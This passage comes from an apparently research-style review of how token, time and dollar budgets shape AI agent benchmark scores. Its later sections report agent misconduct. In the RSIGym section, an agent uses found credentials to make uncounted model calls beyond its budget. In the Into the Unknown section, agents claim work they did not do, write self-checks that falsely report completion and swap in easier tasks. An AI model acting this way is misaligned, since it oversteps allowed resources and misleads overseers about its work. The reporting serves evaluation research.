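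A curve built this way can never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Someone who does not know the answer would have to choose among the submissions. For the runs without feedback, the researchers also scored only the first or the last submission. Scores dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents kept their correct answers.

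To decide whether a curve has reached a plateau, the researchers looked at the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(C) − y(C/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here C is the cap and y is the score in percentage points, so g is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They treated a curve as flat if g was below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a flat curve gains less than 0.3 points when the budget doubles. This is a strict test, because with 100 tasks and five runs on each, two late successes are enough for a curve to count as still rising. On FrontierMath, which has 12 tasks, a single late success gives g = 5.5, so whether a curve counts as flat can depend on one run.

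All six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the capture-the-flag suite were still improving at the budget cap. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A plateau can mean opposite things. On The Last Ones, the oldest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, also levelled off, but it was already completing a large share of the steps.

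METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out in a review of capability metrics that a score at one fixed budget is enough for most purposes if scores reliably level off at fairly low spending. Evaluators often report the score at the point where further spending adds little, but there is no such point if the score keeps rising.

A curve may also flatten because runs end before they use up their tokens. The harness used by McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a separate model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended 92% to 100% of runs on every main benchmark except Terminal-Bench, where about a third of runs used up their tokens. On the other four, a flat curve mostly means that the agent had stopped producing new answers. A different harness might get better results with the same token cap.

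### What the usual budgets miss

These caps are hard to compare with normal practice because few evaluators publish their budgets. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including papers, developers' announcements and leaderboards. They found no token limit in 42, no time limit in 47 and no cost limit in 57.

The researchers found token limits for three of the benchmarks. Terminal-Bench instead has a time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, and evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro stop after 50 to 250 turns. To convert these limits to tokens, the researchers counted the tokens each of their own existing runs had used by the point where the limit would have stopped it. They averaged the counts for each model, then took the median of those averages.

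The results are approximate. Raising the turn limit fivefold, from 50 to 250, raises the estimate 34-fold, from 473,000 tokens to 16 million, probably because agents reread a growing history. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested 27 models on 191 tool-use tasks and found that tokens grew more than proportionally with turns for every model. Converting between tokens and time is also difficult. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of agents on reasoning problems, the model Qwen3.5-27B wrote 25% fewer tokens on competition mathematics in the harness OpenCode than when it answered directly, but took 50% longer.

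The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the cap. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the upper end. The last column, calculated from the others, is the gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
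| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two large average gains cover very different models, and the reported spread of 10 to 11 points is nearly as large as the gains themselves. The 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench came with a budget increase of only 37%. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, which is consistent with the finding that all six models were still improving at the cap. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes, so most Terminal-Bench tasks normally get far fewer tokens.

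AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This is consistent with the table because AISI counts from 1 million tokens to 10 million, while the gains in the table start at 7.3 million and 16 million, after most of the rise. The 25% also appears to be relative to the starting score. AISI gives about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, and on FrontierMath a rise of 11.7 points to a score of 62.5 is a relative gain of 23%. If so, the 25% on software is about 13 points, of which only about one comes at the very end of the range.

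AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. HealthBench fits this explanation because its agents have no tools to test their advice. Laboratory research falls in between because measurements provide feedback, but slowly.

### One long run or ten short ones

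An evaluator can use a token budget for one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with the whole budget to ten runs with a tenth of it each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. They used a pass mark for HealthBench, which otherwise gives partial credit.

| Benchmark | Solved by one run at the cap | Solved by any of ten short runs | Total budget at which ten short runs pull ahead |
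|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

When an agent answers questions without tools, splitting the token budget across several short runs soon works better than one long run as the budget grows. On the three benchmarks with tools, one long run does better until each short run has roughly half a million to three million tokens. Research tasks that take hours presumably need even more tokens per run before splitting helps. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

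The ten-run figures apply only if there is a way to recognize the correct answer among the ten. A test program can do this for software. A chemist with ten proposed syntheses might have to try them all and pay for ten experiments.

### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues separated three ways in which a newer model can do better than an older one. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, a threshold meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve them.

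The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty. The token figures are converted from logarithms.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag suite | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
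| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, and efficiency improved on four. Efficiency is hard to compare because newer models solve harder tasks, which need more tokens. The researchers got much the same result when they kept only the tasks that every model could solve, except on FrontierMath, where only four tasks qualified, too few for an estimate.

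A low cap can hide gains in reach because the tasks that only newer models can solve tend to be hard, and agents often solve hard tasks late in a run. If the cap stops the new model before it succeeds, both models score zero on the task. Gains in efficiency still show up under a low cap. Comparing what two models spend to reach the same score also misses much of the improvement, since the older model may never reach the score that matters.

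Newer models gain more from extra tokens on only some benchmarks. After the first few successes, their curves rose more steeply than those of older models on the capture-the-flag suite, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but showed little or no such difference on the other three. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Newer models may therefore gain more mainly because they can make use of more tokens. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

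All six models in the main experiment are now several releases old. If the useful budget has kept growing, caps of 5 to 30 million tokens will be too low for current models on many tasks. In Cole and colleagues' work, the average Claude Fable 5.2 run used about twice as many tokens as the highest cap in the first table.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI worked with the security company Irregular to test recent models on security tasks with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same logarithmic pattern, with no plateau, for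 seven models on two simulated networks.

In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues broke the smooth overall curve down by task. Successful runs on any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale, so the success rate for that task stays near zero, climbs steeply over a narrow range of budgets and then levels off. If the steep climb comes at different budgets for different tasks, each increase in the cap makes a few more tasks solvable, and the average success rate rises smoothly.

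This also lets evaluators learn something from runs they cut short. Jorgensen and colleagues used a statistical model of these curves and could distinguish successive generations of AI models with 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But the short runs are of limited use because it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve.

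The budget at which a task becomes solvable depends on how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI compared the two for 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own security tasks. For each task, it took the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had succeeded. The relation is a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^α

The fitted exponent α is between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. Taken literally, these rise much faster than the fitted exponent implies, so they are only a loose guide.

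Under a power law, a fixed cap stops the longest tasks first. An agent with C tokens can complete tasks up to a length of about

(C / c)^(1/α)

in human time, and runs out of tokens on anything longer. For example, AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that it tested could finish it with less than 30 million tokens. A benchmark with a low cap may give its short tasks a full attempt and its long tasks only part of one.

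An agent may use many tokens on a long task without being wasteful. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from using more because the task is larger. If token use grows in proportion to the time a person would need, the agent's cost relative to a person's stays constant at fixed prices. The same increase in a cap that allows retries and checks on a one-hour task may go to essential work on a week-long task.

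The evidence covers only software and security, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend. The link is probably weaker in laboratory science, where an experiment may take a technician a week but an agent needs few tokens to order it and read the result.

### Time horizons at two caps

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. If a cap cuts off the longest tasks first, it should lower the horizon. AISI estimated horizons at an 80% success rate under two caps, using only its security tasks.

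| Security tasks only | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The frontier in July 2026 | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

Raising the cap 20-fold lengthened the horizon six- or sevenfold. The power law alone would allow the longest possible task to grow at least 20-fold, so the cap was not the only thing limiting the models.

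The cap also changes how fast AI appears to improve. Researchers often describe progress by how long the horizon takes to double. Raising the cap shortened this doubling time because newer models' horizons grew by a larger factor than older models' did. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the lower cap were doubling every 4.7 months, for models since late 2024. At that rate, they grow about sixfold in a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year. This is only an illustration, because AISI compared the two caps over a shorter period.

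AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two reasons for using the lower cap of 2.5 million tokens. A fixed cap makes results comparable over time, and without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The cap keeps the benchmark useful for ranking models, but the results understate what the models can do.

The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timed human attempts at them. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even under the lower cap, which is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of about two hours. The estimates are rough, and some long tasks evidently need fewer tokens than their length suggests.

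Horizons from different teams are comparable only if the success rate and the budget match. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a horizon of roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That figure is for a 50% success rate and a budget of 2 million tokens, on security tasks that Lyptus chose itself.

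### Budgets in dollars

Measuring budgets in money allows comparison between models with different token prices, but a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per success. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of the models compared, yet each success cost $93, compared with $19 and $11 for the alternatives. More reasoning can also lower the total cost. When GPT-6 Astra ran at high instead of medium reasoning effort, it wrote more per turn, but the average cost of an attempt fell from $11.80 to $10.00 and the success rate rose from 62.5% to 69.0%.

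Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular found that on hard security tasks this cost first falls and then rises as the cap increases. Very short runs rarely succeed, while very long ones include many hopeless attempts. The numbers below are invented.

| Cap, with 100 runs each | Average cost of a run | Successes | Cost per success |
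|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | $1.00 | 2 | $50 |
| 20 million tokens | $3.50 | 14 | $25 |
| 50 million tokens | $8.00 | 20 | $40 |

AISI recommends choosing the cap with the lowest cost per success, which suits a buyer who wants many solved tasks for the money. In the example, though, an evaluator who stopped at 20 million tokens would miss 6 of the 20 successes, so the cap with the lowest cost per success can be too low for finding out what a model can do. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens averaged about $10 each. Repeating them over many tasks was expensive, so AISI developed its *Optimal stopping* tool, which ends the repeats once an estimate is precise enough.

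*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) put a dollar limit on experiments instead. Each agent had to improve an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on one benchmark at a time. It could create training data, train the model, rewrite the model's harness and test the result. All of this counted against a $500 budget, but the agent's own tokens did not. This limit resembles a laboratory budget, which pays for materials and instruments, more closely than a token cap does.

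The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, averaged over five benchmarks. If the result on a benchmark goes from s₀ to s, that share is (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀).

| Agent | Average share achieved | Spent, out of $2,500 | Hours for five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.48 | $1,910 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.45 | $2,084 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.43 | $1,096 | 39 |
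| GPT-6 Astra | 0.41 | $1,343 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.33 | $862 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.21 | $162 | 16 |

All six agents had the same allowance, but their spending differed by a factor of 13. Among the top four, higher spending was not associated with better results. The two weakest agents spent the least, but they ended their runs voluntarily, so a higher limit alone would probably not have helped them.

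Meng and colleagues then repeated four runs with a $1,000 budget, using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Three of the four runs scored higher than before. GPT-6 Astra's gains were small, with 7 more successes in 300 attempts on one benchmark and 5 more in 267 on the other. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440, and its score fell from 0.27 to 0.21. With only one run at each budget, chance could explain most of these differences, and the four pairs show no clear trend.

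The results may be mixed partly because the extra money often went to training that did not help. In eight of ten small comparisons from the $500 runs, the more heavily trained version of the model scored lower. The original limit may also not have constrained the runs. None of the four larger runs used up its $1,000, and Claude Opus 5 had left $60 of its $500 unspent on Terminal-Bench. It still spent almost twice as much with the larger budget, perhaps pacing itself by the limit as some agents did in the work of Cole and colleagues.

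A dollar limit also depends on what the evaluator counts. METR argues that the ideal measure of spending would include all costs, such as those of the agent's tokens and experiments. In a run that Meng and colleagues stopped and excluded, Claude Opus 5 found the login details for its own model service, whose charges did not count against the budget. It sent test requests to about 14 models, checking its balance before and after each request to confirm that it was free. The researchers intervened after 15 requests, worth about six cents in total, had gone through.

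## Working to a deadline and working without one

An agent that knows its limit can plan around it, for example by deciding how long to compare approaches before it settles on one. Two runs with different limits may therefore differ from the first hour, well before either limit is reached. Removing the limit raises another difficulty, because the agent then decides when the run ends.

### Cut-off runs and planned runs

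An evaluator can measure what an agent can do in six hours by giving it a six-hour limit or by scoring a 24-hour run at hour six. The second method requires fewer runs, because one long run yields a whole score curve. The token curves of McFadyen and colleagues and the early leads in AutoResearchExam both come from long runs.

The two methods can give different scores. Let s(t; L) be the average score after t hours when the agent expects to have L hours. A run planned for six hours measures s(6; 6), while the six-hour reading from a 24-hour run measures s(6; 24). METR notes that the two scores can be compared only when the time an agent expects to have left does not influence how it works. That condition fails when an agent plans around its deadline.

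Suppose an agent spends the first third of its time comparing approaches in small experiments, and the rest developing the best one. With a 6-hour limit, it starts developing at hour 2, and with a 24-hour limit, at hour 8.

| Invented scores | Hour 2 | Hour 6 | Hour 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent expects 6 hours | 0.10 | 0.45 | – |
| Agent expects 24 hours | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Six hours into the 24-hour run, the agent would score 0.10, but the same agent reaches 0.45 when told it has only six hours.

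A perfect planner would never do worse for knowing about the shorter deadline, since it could always follow the first six hours of its 24-hour plan. For such an agent, s(6; 6) is at least as high as s(6; 24), so a score taken partway through a long run may understate what it can do under a shorter deadline but cannot overstate it. For real agents, the error could go either way, because an agent that misjudges the time may start an experiment it cannot finish or settle on a poor idea in a hurry.

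Some harnesses themselves adapt to the time limit. MLEvolve, a harness for machine-learning competitions, keeps a tree of candidate programs and chooses which one to improve next. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) explains that MLEvolve's preference for little-tried candidates shrinks as the run goes on. Once half the time has passed, it also starts choosing from a ranking of the best candidates so far. A six-hour run therefore starts favouring the best candidates at hour three, while a 24-hour run is still exploring at hour six.

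METR says evaluators should ideally tell both agents and human participants their budget and how their work will be scored, but notes that nobody knows how large the effect is in practice. The effect may well be larger in laboratory work, where a deadline can rule out some experiments entirely. A scientist with three days cannot use a cell culture that takes five, and would plan differently from the start.

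### The same hour under different deadlines

Brilliantov and colleagues looked for the effect on 29 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past data-science competitions on the website Kaggle. The score is the percentage of human entries that the agent beats. They ran a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro in one long session per task, under different time limits. The instructions differed only in the stated limit and in the messages about remaining time that the harness sent whenever the agent stopped early.

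Scores rose steadily as the time limit increased. Scores at the same elapsed time also differed markedly depending on how much total time the agent had been told it had. Brilliantov and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent adjusts its balance between exploring and refining to the time available.

The experiment covers only one model. It also scores the agent on whichever submission did best on the hidden test data, but in practice an agent has to choose a submission without seeing those results. The size of the effect could differ if the score were based on the agent's own choice.

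A separate analysis of 24-hour runs by agents using two open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, fits the same explanation. Early in a run, the agents' techniques were spread fairly evenly over preparing the data, designing features, choosing a model architecture and training. They later shifted toward methods for gaining extra points, such as combining the predictions of several models, and this shift continued until the end. However, an agent has to build several models before it can combine them, so some of the shift may reflect the natural order of the work. The analysis did not compare different limits, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

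An agent can plan around a deadline only if it can check the time. Brilliantov and colleagues gave GLM 5.2 a tool that reports the time remaining and the state of the hardware, then tested the model without it. They also tried automatic reminders after 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the time had passed. The last column gives the share of competitions in which the agent's result would have earned a medal.

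| GLM 5.2, 24 hours, 29 tasks | Human entries beaten | Medals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tools | 69.3% | 59.4% |
| No tools for background jobs | 70.5% | 62.1% |
| No tools for background jobs, time or hardware | 65.3% | 50.6% |
| Standard tools plus four reminders | 63.9% | 48.9% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the agent had the tool for checking time and hardware, and the agent did worse without it. Some of that loss may come from the missing hardware information. The reminders also lowered scores, by more than chance would easily explain, perhaps because unexpected messages distracted the agent. Two evaluators who both announce a 24-hour limit can therefore get different scores depending on how they let the agent keep track of time.

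*AgentTime* gives a reason the tool might matter, which is that language models have no internal clock and have to infer the time from what they read. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, who built the benchmark, asked GPT-5.6 Sol how long its finished runs had taken, its answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After they removed timestamps and other clues from the record, the typical error grew to a factor of 5.4. Most of that increase came from short exam questions, but without those the error was still a factor of 1.7.

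### Asking an agent to work longer

The main experiment in *AgentTime* tested whether agents work for as long as a user asks. It used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including exam questions, programming, office work and a few research projects. Each agent attempted each task three times from scratch, each time with an added instruction to work for the whole of a stated period. The three periods usually differed by a factor of four, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours.

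The stated period was only a request. A run could continue after the period ended, and nobody restarted an agent that finished early. A hidden cutoff at twice the longest period for each task ended only 41 of about 2,000 runs.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
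| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8-fold | 5.0-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2-fold | 12.1-fold |

The last column comes from a power law fitted to runs on the same task:

running time ≈ c × (requested time)^β

The exponent β is 0.24 for Fable 5.1, 0.58 for Sol and 0.90 for Astra, where 1 means an agent follows requests exactly and 0 means it ignores them. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks, each model's exponent moved by about 0.15. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra stayed at about 0.7, so the difference comes mostly from the models.

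Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over the requested time on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The requested time affected it much more on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. Its exponent was 0.77 on five such benchmarks, compared with 0.16 on the other 13. Even on open-ended tasks, it often stopped early. On one optimization problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

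Two agents told to spend eight hours on a task may work for different lengths of time, so an evaluator should report each agent's working time alongside its score.

Running time can be misleading because some agents waited for the time to pass. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 Astra runs that had ended on time, leaving out the exam questions. In 11 of them the agent was still changing its result near the end or waiting for a job it needed. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. Similarly, on an exam question, Fable 5.1 had its answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then called the clock repeatedly until the period was over. The idle time would look like a plateau on a score curve drawn from such a run.

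From the shortest request to the longest, typically a 16-fold increase, the score stayed the same on 62% to 64% of tasks, depending on the agent. It rose on 23% to 25% and fell on about one in eight. Each task was run only once per period, so some of these changes are due to chance. If most of the falls are, a similar number of the rises probably are too, and more time made a real difference on perhaps one task in ten.

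That result is weak evidence about long research projects. Nearly a quarter of the 222 tasks are exam questions, which an agent either gets right or wrong and often gets right within a minute or two. The shortest runs also lasted longer than requested, so actual run times differed less than the requested times, especially for Fable 5.1. Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours. Longer requests did help on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable 5.1 scored 36% with a request of 15 minutes and 100% with a request of an hour.

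### When the agent decides to stop

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran all 222 tasks with no requested period and no limit, so the agent chose when to stop. The median run lasted 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

In general, if L is the limit and Q is the time at which the agent would stop by itself, then

length of the run = the smaller of L and Q

Without a limit, Q alone determines when a run ends. Even a limit that no run reaches has an effect if Q changes with L. Q clearly does change for an agent like Astra, which works 12 times longer when asked for 16 times as much, and for those of Cole and colleagues' agents that paced themselves by the limit.

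An agent can also stop long before a generous limit. In another experiment by Brilliantov and colleagues, agents given 12 hours used far less on average, partly because their instructions allowed only one full-scale training run per attempt.

When an agent stops early, many evaluators prompt it to continue. In the long sessions run by Brilliantov and colleagues, the harness sent the agent a short message with the remaining time whenever it stopped. *PostTrainBench* is a benchmark in which agents train small language models further. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that, according to a note on the benchmark's leaderboard, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before the time ran out.

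When evaluators send an agent back to work after it claims to be finished, the rule for ending a run becomes part of the harness. One evaluator may accept the agent's first claim, another may send it back five times, and a third may send it back until the money runs out. All three could say their tests had no time limit, yet the same model could score differently on each. Results from tests without a time limit are hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports what ended the runs.

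### Open problems with no time limit

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, removed the time limit on tasks much closer to scientific research. They asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists proposed 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science. An agent receives the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction, and the conditions a successful follow-up must meet. It must then do the research and submit a new paper with code and records of its experiments. All the work is computational, so the benchmark does not test how agents handle slow physical experiments.

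The scientists helped set the computing resources. Six of the problems came with eight high-end graphics processors each, and the other nine with a 32-thread server. There was no time limit because the problems are so hard.

In early tests, agents often ended their sessions without a complete submission. Lee and colleagues therefore relaunched an agent whenever it stopped, up to five times, and asked it to assess the state of its work. The run ended if the agent judged its submission complete. The agent's judgement remained the main stopping rule, but the agent had several chances to reconsider.

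Nine agents produced 135 submissions in 1,943 hours, or about 14 hours each. An automated judge checked every submission for three things:

| Condition | Submissions that met it fully, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Integrity: the paper's claims match the code and records | 21 |
| Completeness: all required files and contents are present | 1 |
| Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's standard | 0 |

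These criteria are strict, because failing a single item means missing the condition. If passing 90% of the items were enough, GPT-6 Astra would have met the completeness condition on 8 of its 15 submissions and the sufficiency condition on 4. But many failures were clear-cut. In 128 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate, although the instructions listed them and the agent had no time limit. In 68, the paper reported work that the agent had not done.

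Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out why. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch program included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a second program to check for completion, which took its list of experiments from the first and so reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on this check in later reviews, so relaunching the agent did not help.

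In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and moved on anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method fell short of the target for data efficiency and did worse than the baseline on all three materials used to test whether it generalized. It wrote up the shortfall instead of improving the method. In 21 runs, the agent replaced the work it had agreed to do with something smaller or easier.

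Longer runs did not produce better papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for a median of 19.5 hours and passed 52% of the items on the science and the required contents, while GPT-5.6 Sol worked for a median of 2.9 hours and passed 75%. Lee and colleagues measured the relation between run length and score with Somers' D, a statistic between −1 and 1 that is positive when the longer of two runs usually has the higher score. It was −0.32 between agents on the same problem, so the slower agent usually did worse, and −0.06 between problems attempted by the same agent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

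Neither number measures what would happen if an agent worked longer. The slow agents were mostly the weaker ones, which explains the first result. A given agent probably takes longer and scores lower on harder problems, which could hide a real benefit of extra time. Because the agents chose their own running times, the comparison has the same weakness as a medical study in which patients choose their own doses.

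The agents' judgement seems to be improving. GPT-6 Astra met the integrity condition on 11 of 15 submissions, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced the only complete submission. Future agents may therefore make better use of unlimited time than most of those tested here.

### Six days and $3,000

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents an explicit but generous budget. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data has become unreliable because the data have changed. An agent worked on each question, and the original authors then graded its paper as conference reviewers would.

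The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 for model calls and separate credits for GPUs. The deadline was originally 120 hours, but the researchers extended it by 24 hours near the end because the agents, in their own reviews, still rated the drafts below the standard for acceptance. The agents had therefore planned for five days, and their runs may differ from runs with a six-day deadline from the start.

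*AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the two agents spent $1,130 and $1,235, leaving most of their money unspent. Both made their most important decisions very early. On the personality question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the tabular question, the agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It spent the rest of the project on a paper arguing that the task could not be done in the intended way.

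The extra day did not change this pattern. The agent on the personality question spent nine hours of it testing a new method, which failed. The agent on the tabular question kept revising its paper, but its own reviewer still gave the final draft a weak reject. The original authors were harsher, giving the personality paper a 2 ("Reject") and the tabular paper a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, which may have affected their judgement. But they criticized basic flaws, such as poorly chosen data and conclusions that did not follow from the experiments.

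The researchers repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This time a loop sent the agent back to work whenever it stopped with budget remaining. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It used most of the money to try out ideas and began larger experiments only when little was left. The few hundred dollars it then had for writing the paper covered only a couple of drafts. The original authors did not grade this paper, but the automated reviewer rejected its drafts as well.

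The announced budget of six days and $3,000 is therefore a poor guide to what any of these runs consumed. Claude Opus 4.8 used nearly all of the time and less than half of the money, while GPT-5.6 Sol used all of the money and about a third of the time.

### Whether a larger budget would have helped

The researchers doubt that more time would have changed the outcome. They point out that neither Claude run used up its resources, and that the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not their number. The human authors had helped set the budget at a level they considered sufficient for the question. The researchers suspect that even several more weeks would have produced a longer paper with the same central flaws. They are more hopeful about reasoning effort, because earlier trial runs with reasoning switched off finished within a few days and produced weaker literature reviews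 and much worse writing.

For the two Claude runs, this argument is convincing for the spending cap, since an agent that spends $1,200 out of $3,000 would probably not have written a better paper with a cap of $6,000. It is weaker for the time limit, because the agents knew their deadline, and an agent that expects to have a month might explore for longer before it commits. Both agents stopped exploring far earlier than they had planned, which suggests they would have done the same with a later deadline, but nobody has tested this.

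The argument does not work for the GPT-5.6 Sol run, which ran out of money. The researchers say this partly explains why its experiments were too small. With $6,000, it might have run the larger experiments it had only just begun, or spent the extra money on still more ideas. The run is censored, so its failure is weak evidence about what the agent could have done.

The comparison with the human authors is also uncertain. They worked on their papers for much longer than six days and used far more computing time, but each of their papers covered more than the one question the agent received. The study consists of only three main runs on two questions, with models that are no longer the newest.

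The other experiments suggest that whether extra time helps depends on the kind of task. Brilliantov and colleagues found that longer limits kept raising scores on machine-learning competitions, where an agent can measure each attempt against data with known answers. Open-ended research offers no such measurement, so the agent has to judge for itself whether a result is good enough. In both *Into the Unknown* and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents often judged this badly and seldom started over when an approach had failed. More time does not help an agent that wrongly believes it has finished or keeps refining a failed approach.

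That explanation is plausible but untested, because neither of the two research studies varied the budget. A direct test would give the same agent the same open question under several announced budgets, with several runs at each. The harness would follow one fixed rule for sending the agent back to work, and reviewers who did not know the budgets would grade the papers. Each run can cost thousands of dollars, and each paper takes an expert days to review.

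## Preparation before the clock starts

Time limits, token caps and announced deadlines apply once a run starts, but much of the work that determines the result may happen earlier. A developer may have trained the model on similar tasks, an engineer may have spent weeks on the harness, and the agent may start with notes from runs that took days. Preparation here means any time, compute or other resources used before the measured run that raise its score. Two systems with the same 24-hour limit can differ by months of preparation.

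| Form of preparation | Who pays for it | How benchmark reports usually treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model on similar tasks | The model's developer | Not counted |
| Tuning the harness | The developer or the evaluator | Not counted, though reports may name the harness |
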